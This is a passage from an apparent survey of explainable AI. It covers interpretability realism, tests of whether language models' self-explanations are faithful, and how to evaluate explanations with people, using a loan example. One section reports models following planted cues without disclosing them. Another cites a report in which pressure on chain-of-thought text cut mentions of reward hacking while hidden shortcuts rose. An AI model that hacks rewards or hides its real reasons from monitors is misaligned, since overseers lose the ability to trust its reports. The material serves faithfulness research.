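A realist can accept these results and still hold that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. There plainly is one in the example with units A and B, because both units carry the default and a circuit with only one of them is incomplete. On this view, if many circuits pass the usual tests, that would mean the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in reply that realists have as much reason as anyone to care about identifiability, since they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

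Some networks may not have one correct simple description. A network's complete computation is a matter of fact, but an algorithm describing it omits most of the details, and two people can reasonably omit different ones. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

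A pragmatist would judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that developers can use them to fix faults and anticipate failures. The GPT-2 circuit passed a test of this kind. Because the circuit relies on finding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more mistakes if both names appeared twice. When they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. Repeating "John" instead did not cause this problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, so the test supports their account but doesn't show that the circuit was needed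 to find them.

Lee and colleagues cite a less successful explanation, based on an internal feature that seemed to control whether a model declined requests in chat but did not generalise to ordinary web text. An explanation that predicts well on familiar inputs can fail on new ones, so pragmatists also need varied tests and controls with random networks.

A developer should often run much the same tests whichever of the two views she holds. If she wanted the bank's network to ignore past defaults and trusted the circuit with only unit A, she would ablate A and find that the decisions stayed the same, because unit B still carries the information about defaults. The explanation would fail as a guide to control because it omits B, which is also why a realist would call it incomplete.

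## How can a model's own account of its reasoning be checked?

Circuit tests need access to a network's internal parts, which most people who use a language model don't have. They can ask the model for its reasons instead, but a self-explanation is the hardest kind of explanation to judge. An attribution method uses a formula to calculate its numbers from the model's outputs, but no formula connects a self-explanation to whatever produced the answer. Language models also learn from human writing, in which people often give reasons for decisions, so they can write plausible reasons whether or not those reasons affected the answer. If the bank used a language model, a sensible paragraph about past defaults would be no evidence that the default had affected its decision.

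Self-explanations take two forms. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have influenced that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the model produces this explanation in a separate computation, which could generate a plausible story from the answer alone. A chain of thought is reasoning the model writes before it answers. Reasoning models, which *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) examines, routinely write one. The answer builds on this text, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, though it may leave out other causes.

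### Planting a cause

One test adds something to the input that changes the answer, then checks whether the account mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that favours a wrong option.
3. Compare how often the model picks that option with and without the cue. The difference is the cue's effect.
4. Ask the model why it chose its answer, and check whether it mentions the cue.

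Turpin and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 and found that models often did not mention such cues in their reasoning. Eftekharizadeh ran a version on 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The cue was a sentence saying a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that mention the cue | The same, when the model followed the cue |
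|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 3.12% |

Without the cue, the models chose the option it named about 22% of the time. An explanation that defends this option only on its merits is therefore misleading in most cases, because the model would not have chosen it without the cue. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue most often when it chose a different option (16.7%), so its higher overall rate of mentioning the cue does not show that it disclosed the cue's influence more often.

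These are small models, and their explanations were limited to 48 tokens, a few dozen words. A careful search of all the explanations, including a fourth model's, found only eight mentions of the cue that the automatic count had missed, seven of them cut off by the limit. Longer explanations might have mentioned the cue more often, but the gap between the cue's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it is too large for the missed mentions to matter.

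A more serious limitation is that the researcher has to know a cause in advance. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that the test becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue has nothing to disclose. Success with planted cues may also not carry over to other settings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

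Karvonen and colleagues instead look for the causes of behaviour that nobody planted. An AI agent finds an odd response, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the response recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that returns a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An account of this mistake that left out the names would miss its main known cause.

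### Altering the written reasoning

A researcher can also edit a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. She stops the model after it has written its reasoning but before it answers. She then cuts the reasoning short, rewords it, adds a mistake to it or replaces it with meaningless filler, and lets the model answer from there. Lanham and colleagues used these tests in 2023 and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others.

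Suppose a bank's language model writes that an applicant's debt is too high for her income, and then refuses the loan. A researcher changes this sentence to say that the debt is low. If the model now approves the loan, the sentence affected the decision. If it still refuses, the sentence may have been unnecessary to the decision, but the model may also have detected that the edited sentence contradicts the application, or had other sufficient reasons to refuse. As a control, the researcher can reword the original sentence without changing its meaning, which should leave the decision the same.

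A model's account can clearly affect its decision and still be incomplete. The applicant's postcode might have led the model to write harshly about her debt, and those harsh words might then have led to the refusal. Editing the sentence about debt would change the decision, so the chain of thought would pass the test without mentioning the postcode. To find this cause, the researcher would have to change the postcode in the application.

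### Predicting the answer to a related question

The third test checks whether an account helps someone predict what the model will do next. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, to language models' explanations. The predictor can be a person or another model. The version by Mayne and colleagues, published in February 2026, uses models:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
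2. The researchers choose a related question.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the related question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

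$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanations. If they get 70 of 100 related loan applications right without explanations and 79 with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions less accurate. When the predictors are nearly perfect without explanations, the denominator is small and the measure becomes unstable.

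The choice of related questions matters a great deal. In an example from Chen's work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which wasn't needed to explain the first answer. Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions by using pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

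The test covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five models as predictors. On average, every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). Average NSG was much higher for diabetes (42.8%) than for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The actual NSG with the model's explanations was 35.6%, less than half of that maximum.

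The averages also don't show that some explanations mislead. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second wrongly.

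### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation could help a predictor by stating sensible considerations, even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference (points) |
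|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those written by another model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Such an explanation may still be true of the first model, since two models that refuse the same applicant may both do so because of her debt. However, the full NSG greatly overstates how much a model's explanations reveal about that model in particular.

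The remaining advantage could also arise without the model having any access to the computation behind a particular answer. If a model has learned to associate debt with risk, this association may shape both its decisions and what it writes about them. Its explanations would then fit its behaviour better than another model's explanations would.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B's chains of thought raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers, so much of the benefit came from information about the task. Fluency contributed little. When a language model rewrote an attribution method's output as a smooth sentence, the gain was only about 2 points, while a fixed template that quoted the passage's most important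 sentence gained 10 to 17.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using data about the model itself and, separately, data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Without this training, models did badly on the simpler task of predicting whether removing a planted cue would change their answer. Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no, although the right answer was yes in exactly half the cases.

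These results are compatible with the advantage Mayne and colleagues measured. Their outside models saw only the question and the answer, while Karvonen's had trained on nearly 24,000 examples of the other model's behaviour. That much training may teach an outside model as much about the other model as that model can report about itself. The tasks and model sizes also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

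### Usefulness and faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria, and that knowing those criteria helps people predict related answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to explain themselves, uses the same test but makes a weaker claim, calling an explanation useful if it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model might explain that it refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb", and no others. This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a developer can use it to predict exactly where the model will go wrong.

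A model's account of its reasoning can help someone predict its answers to related questions without being faithful, just as a surrogate model based on postcodes can predict loan refusals that depend on past defaults. A faithful account may also fail to help, either because the predictor had already guessed the answer or because the related question depends on something the account had no reason to cover.

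The result also depends on whether a person or a model makes the predictions, and on which model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and 15 when a stronger one did. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A gain for a model is therefore poor evidence of a gain for people. Hong and Roth also say that their results do not show that the explanations are faithful.

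A gain in prediction is better evidence of faithfulness if it exceeds the gain from other models' explanations and if the related questions vary the factors that the account mentions. Even then, it is evidence about how inputs affect answers, not about the internal steps between them. That effect is what matters for the refused applicant, and the bank can check it without a predictor. If her debt is the reason given in the model's account, the bank can run the model many times with her real debt and many times with a lower one, then compare the rates of refusal. The repeated runs are needed because a language model's answer can vary from run to run.

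### What would falsify a claim about self-explanation?

When a model's account leaves out a cue that changed its answer, the computation that wrote the account may not have used the cue, or may have used it without naming it. The text looks the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh's September 2026 paper examines the models' internals. It proposes that every favourable result be compared with a control that follows the same procedure but removes the identity of the cue, and that only the effect beyond that control count as evidence.

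Three kinds of evidence failed this standard in the three models in the table above. For example, copying internal activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the explanation, but activity from a run with a different cue shifted it almost as much (0.189 against 0.194), so the effect depended little on which option the cue named. In another test, a pattern in Llama-3.2-3B's activity identified the cue very accurately, and editing it had a larger effect than editing a random pattern. However, a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of this effect, and the standard was less than half.

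A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits in the test and its control differed in size. Switching the cue also changed two things at once, the option it named and whether it agreed with the answer being explained. So although the written accounts omit the cue, Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether the models use it when they explain themselves. A failed control means only that the evidence does not establish that they do, since the cue could act through an untested route.

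### Training a model on what it writes

Developers can train models on any of these tests, but the result depends on what they reward. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of edits, so a model could score well only by predicting those effects. Training that acts directly on what the model writes in its reasoning is riskier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run with this kind of pressure. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of these shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

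A bank could cause a similar problem by penalising its language model whenever the model's account of its reasoning mentioned an applicant's postcode. The postcode would probably disappear from these accounts, but the bank would still have to change it in real applications to find out whether it affected the decisions.

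## What makes an explanation good for the person who receives it?

The tests described so far mostly compare an explanation with the model. An explanation could pass all of them and still not help the refused applicant understand the decision, so psychological criteria matter too. Miller (2017), who surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers mostly rely on their own intuitions about these criteria. He also argues that the experts who understand a model best are poorly suited to judge whether laypeople will find an explanation of it useful.

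### Contrast, selection and conversation

According to Miller, when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

The same decision can require different answers for different foils. In the invented loan example, the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.65. Suppose the applicant's brother has also defaulted and owes as much as she does, but earns more. He scores 0.6 and gets a loan. If she asks why the bank refused her and not him, the answer is her income. Her colleague earns as little as she does, but has never defaulted and owes little, so he scores 0.1. If she asks about him instead, the answer is her default and her debt, either of which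 would have been enough for a refusal. If the bank's letter lists reasons without a comparison, she has to guess which of these questions they answer.

According to Miller, people also rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very long list, though cognitive biases influence the choice. A short explanation can therefore suit people and still be true of the model, but the causes it includes should depend on the question. For example, the letter that cites default and debt leaves out income, which matters most if she asks what to change.

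Causes usually work better than statistics. If the bank wrote that it refuses 90% of applicants like her, she would still want to know why. Miller argues that people find a statistical pattern unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes it, though probability still matters to whether an explanation is true.

Finally, explaining is a social activity, and a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. Mueller and colleagues connect this to research on conversation, which holds that speakers rely on shared knowledge and that what they leave out matters. Explaining something the listener already knows can wrongly suggest that she does not understand it. A standard letter cannot adapt to what she knows, but the bank can let her ask further questions.

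Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to each other. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to machines and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from machines as from people. Even if that is right, meeting people's expectations may not help them make better decisions.

### Simple and broad explanations

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much evidence it takes to overcome people's preference for simple explanations. In one experiment, 144 students played the doctor of an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. The students read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, then chose the most satisfying explanation.

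The single disease always affected 50 aliens. Lombrozo varied how common the other two were across eight versions of the story, with 18 students reading each. In the most extreme version, they affected 610 and 620 aliens. If the diseases are independent, the chance of having both is

$$\frac{610}{750} \times \frac{620}{750} \approx 0.67,$$

compared with 50/750, or about 0.07, for the single disease. The two-disease explanation was therefore ten times as likely, but 39% of the students still chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, 71% did.

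Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely relative to the pair, so they did take the numbers into account. But as a group, they chose as if the single disease were about four times as likely, relative to the pair, as the numbers implied. Weak arithmetic does not explain this well, because 69% could calculate a joint probability when asked, and this ability had little connection with which explanation they chose.

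The preference can also distort how people remember the evidence. In another experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

In a further experiment, Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, and only 17% chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61% at the same odds in the earlier experiment, where students did not have this information. People seem to use simplicity in place of probabilities they do not have. This is reasonable when causes are rare and independent, because one rare event is more likely than two. It misleads when the causes are common, when they tend to occur together, or when only a combination produces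 the effect.

The loan refusal involves such a combination, so a letter that cites only the default would be simple but misleading. The bank should not assume that applicants would dislike a two-part reason. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that people preferred simple explanations most strongly when they had two separate effects to explain, as with the alien's symptoms. The preference was modest when two causes together were enough to produce one effect, as low income and high debt are for the refusal, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

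People may also count causes in different ways. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number of root causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. If the applicant lost her job, and this led to the low income, debt and default in her file, then the job loss is the single root cause of all three. But citing it doesn't explain how the model combined those facts.

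The job loss is also a broad explanation, meaning that it accounts for many observations at once. Lombrozo describes a 1993 study by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which people rated pregnancy as a better explanation for a woman's tiredness, weight gain and upset stomach than a combination of three separate causes. She points out that they may just have judged the combination less likely. It is also easy to make an explanation broad by making it vague. "You are a high-risk borrower" fits every refusal the bank issues but does not explain what set any one applicant apart.

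### Why the feeling of understanding is a weak test

An evaluator could simply ask people whether they understand an explanation. The main evidence against relying on their answers is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describe the procedure:

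1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated their original understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation, and gave a new rating after each.

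The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were surprised by how little they knew. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

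The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Meyers and colleagues (2023) showed in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Questions with right and wrong answers are a better measure of what someone knows.

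Ylikoski lists several causes that Keil suggested for the illusion. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. They may understand what a part does and assume they also know how it works. They also rarely have to explain things, so they get little feedback. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. A loan officer who uses the bank's system every day could easily make this mistake.

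Some explanations make people feel they understand although they explain almost nothing. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some read circular explanations, for example that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made such explanations more satisfying but no easier to comprehend. Invented technical words had a similar effect. Participants seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gap they had noticed in the explanation.

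By contrast, jargon never raised satisfaction with explanations that were already complete, and it made them harder to understand. It also raised satisfaction with circular explanations less when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write an explanation themselves. A bank could exploit the effect by writing that an applicant's "composite risk index exceeded the portfolio tolerance". This only means that the bank refused her because her score was too high, but it might satisfy her more than the plain version.

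According to Ylikoski, the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that we should give up the notion of understanding altogether, because overconfidence often influences the sense of understanding and makes it a poor source of information. Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of explanation and relies on a general human bias towards overconfidence, which other researchers have disputed. Keil's experiments are better evidence that the feeling is unreliable, because they found a specific error in how people judge their explanatory knowledge. But they don't support abandoning the notion of understanding, since they are evidence of an illusion only if real understanding differs from the feeling of it.

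The feeling can still be useful. Keil suggests it gives people the confidence to try things, guides their search for knowledge and helps them judge when they know enough to stop. Satisfying curiosity is also rewarding, which motivates people to learn. Nobody has time to understand everything fully, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that science works even though scientists may share many of the layperson's limitations. But the feeling does harm if it makes people stop too early. An applicant who finds the jargon satisfying may not ask the question that would have led her to look at her income.

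### Understanding as a set of abilities

If understanding is not a feeling, evaluators need another way to recognise it. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing it through what a person can do. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, which they derive from philosophy, psychology, education and AI. For the loan model, an evaluator could test them like this:

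| Ability | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information refers to | Say whether a score of 0.7 leads to approval or refusal |
| Assessing | Judging when an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate | Spot a refusal based on a wrong entry in the file |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Say what the bank would decide if only the applicant's debt fell |
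| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | Choose the one fact whose change would reverse the refusal |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing how the parts work together | Say why removing the default would not be enough |
| Designing | Specifying a system that meets given requirements | Write readable lending rules that are accurate and fair enough |

An evaluator can check the answers to most of these tests against the invented loan scores.

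Researchers have tested most of these abilities in experiments. Speith and colleagues cite studies in which people chose between classifiers, predicted the output of a decision tree, or identified which values would have to change to alter a classification. They know of no experiment that tested designing. They arrange the clusters as a pyramid because some abilities tend to be more demanding than others, but an explanation does not always need to support the most demanding ones. Someone rejected by a hiring system may only need to assess whether a protected attribute such as her sex influenced the decision. An auditor also has to predict whether the system will keep treating groups fairly, and a developer correcting unfairness must be able to intervene.

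One objection is that a person can understand something without being able to show it, for example because she lacks the words. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but argue that they capture enough to be useful. Another objection is that people can repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess correctly. The remedy is better testing, such as asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict a range of cases. In the loan example, one correct prediction would prove little because there are only two possible outcomes.

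The philosopher Maya Krishnan would set understanding aside and aim directly at goals such as fairness, which would avoid relying on a vague concept. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals often require the same ability, and that evaluators need to know how an explanation is supposed to help achieve a goal. For example, if applicants who receive an explanatory letter still fail to get loans, a test of their abilities can show whether they misunderstood the letter or understood it but could not raise their incomes.

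### Helping people explain things to themselves

In an early model of XAI from 2018, the system delivers an explanation, the user understands it, and performance improves. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, reject this as "spoon feeding". The first of their twelve principles is that all explanation involves self-explanation. Users actively try to make sense of a system, so a good explanation gives them material to build and correct their own picture of it, called a mental model.

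A useful explanation can show people the model's failures and cases close to a decision boundary, and let them change an input and see what happens. Changing inputs would have helped the applicant Günther and colleagues describe, whom the bank advised to raise her account balance. She could have entered her planned savings, her higher income and her age in two years' time, and seen whether the model would approve her.

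Hoffman and colleagues use this idea to defend counterfactuals against the criticism that they lack explanatory value because they provide no causal model. In their view, this criticism wrongly assumes that explaining ends when the user receives an explanation, whereas a counterfactual can show her how to explore further. They add that contrasts may help only people who already know how the system normally behaves.

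Explanations also have to fit users' goals, including those of their wider work. Someone who asks "How do I avoid the failure modes?" needs different information from someone who asks why the system did not choose another option. People want explanations most when something surprises them or blocks a goal, so it may be unnecessary to display reasons all the time. People may also ignore the explanations they get. Hoffman and colleagues cite a nutrition study in which people made better decisions when they saw an explanation without the AI's recommendation than when they saw both.

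According to the other principles, explanation is a continuing interaction, trust can change quickly, and evaluations should include realistic tasks, representative users and interviews about how those users reasoned. The principles summarise research and experience, especially from the DARPA programme, and Hoffman and colleagues offer them as guidance for developers. The principles are more useful for finding what an evaluation has overlooked than for proving that an explanation works.

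### Six psychological criteria

The research supports six criteria for judging what an explanation does for its recipient:

- **Comprehensibility:** the person can follow the words, numbers or images.
- **Relevance to the question asked:** the explanation addresses the comparison or goal behind her question.
- **Satisfaction:** she feels that the explanation is good enough.
- **An accurate mental model:** her beliefs about how the system behaves are correct, in as much detail as she needs.
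- **Appropriate reliance:** she follows the system's output when it is right and not when it is wrong.
- **The ability to act or contest:** she can work towards a different outcome, or challenge the decision if it is unsound.

Satisfaction is the weakest evidence of understanding among these, but it can show whether people are likely to stop asking questions. How much the others matter depends on the person's role. Appropriate reliance matters a lot for a loan officer who can overrule the model, but it hardly applies to an applicant who is subject to the decision.

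An explanation that fits someone's existing mental model does not necessarily make that model more accurate. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations that referred to the same cues, such as personal detail and emotional tone. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations rated higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But ratings do not show whether participants could predict the fake-review detector's output or notice its mistakes. The explanations were also written in sentences, unlike the highlighting, so familiar cues may not account for all of the difference.

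### One refusal, three explanations

The applicant, a loan officer and a developer could all ask why the model refused this application, but they would need different answers:

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would have got me the loan? | Should I follow the model in this case? | Does the model combine these facts sensibly? |
| Useful explanation | A higher income would have been enough, but clearing the default would not | The facts used, the distance from the threshold and the kinds of case where the model often errs | The scores for every combination of facts, and the parts of the model that combine them |
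| Most important criterion | Ability to act or contest | Appropriate reliance | Accurate mental model |

The applicant also needs to know which facts the bank used, in case one is wrong. Suppose the default on her record belongs to someone else with the same name. She has good reason to have it removed, but the model would still refuse her afterward. An explanation that helps her contest the record should also tell her that correcting it will not get her the loan.

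The loan officer may have information that the model lacks. If the file records only whether an applicant has ever defaulted, the officer might discover that her default was small and twenty years old. That would be a reason to give the default less weight, but it would not show that the model would approve her without it. To decide whether to overrule the model, the officer needs to know how reliable it is for applicants with low incomes and high debts.

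The large joint effect of income and debt could be sensible, because a debt is harder to repay on a low income, or it could come from a few unusual cases in the training data. The developer cannot tell which from one refused application, so they need an explanation of the model's general behaviour that is detailed enough to show where to intervene if something is wrong.

Hoffman and colleagues report that expert users can prefer less detail, presumably because they can connect the main causes themselves, while non-experts may need more help to make sense of them. An experienced loan officer might need only the words "debt too high for income", but the applicant might need a worked example with her own figures.

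## How can one test whether people understand and use an explanation well?

To find out whether an explanation gives the applicant, the loan officer or the developer what they need, an evaluator has to test it on people like them. Researchers seldom do this. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

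The real share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study" and could miss papers that described their experiments only in those words. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, in which one in five tested with users. But they point out that even a tenfold increase would bring their figure to only 7%. Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse explanation.

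### Levels, stages and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the most widely used classification of evaluation methods in 2017. It has three levels, which Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, summarise as follows:

- Functionally-grounded methods use mathematical tests and involve no people. They are cheap, but cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone.
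- Human-grounded methods test the explanation on any willing person in a general setting. They cost more and reveal how people process explanations, but say little about specialised work.
- Application-grounded methods test it on experts who do a specific task. They take the most time and money, but come closest to real use.

Speith and Langer add a second classification, based on whether the evaluator measures the explanatory information itself, the understanding it should lead to, or the end that understanding should serve, such as fairer decisions or well-placed trust. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The two classifications are independent, so a bank could test understanding either on online volunteers or on its own loan officers.

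The table lists six methods, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Method | Stage | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's checklist | Explanatory information | The explanation has stated features, such as clarity | Whether users understand it |
| Satisfaction ratings | Mostly explanatory information | Users feel that the explanation is good enough | Whether they are right |
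| Forward simulation | Understanding | Users can predict the model's output | Whether they would notice its mistakes |
| Questions about what the explanation does not show | Understanding | Users know the limits of the explanation | Whether they respect those limits when they act |
| Decisions made with the model | Ends | Users decide better in the test | Whether they would also do so at work |
| Outcomes in real work | Ends | The explanation achieves its purpose in this setting | Why it succeeded or failed |

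The checklist is a form of verification, because an expert compares the explanation with a list of requirements. The other five are meant to validate the explanation, although satisfaction ratings do so only weakly.

### Checklists and satisfaction ratings

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a checklist and a rating scale. Researchers who did not build the system use the Explanation Goodness Checklist to judge properties of an explanation, such as clarity and precision, without reference to any particular user. An expert could check the bank's letter this way in a few minutes.

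The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for users who have already worked with the system. They rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements, for example that the explanation "has sufficient detail", that it "seems complete", and that it lets them judge when to trust the tool. These statements are very similar to the checklist's, but an expert can compare the letter with the model's scores to see whether it is complete, while the applicant can only say whether it seems complete. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' definition of satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand.

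Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). Whether it measures what they want to know is a question of construct validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. The two main threats to validity are that the test may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure and that something unrelated may affect the scores. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, for instance, empty jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. This isn't a problem if the ratings are meant to measure satisfaction, but it makes them invalid as a measure of understanding.

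The original evidence for the scale is thin. At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On an index from −1 to 1, average agreement was 0.43 among those with PhDs and 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a guideline that sets the minimum at 0.50. They dropped one statement that many people found confusing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different items, was high, at 0.86.

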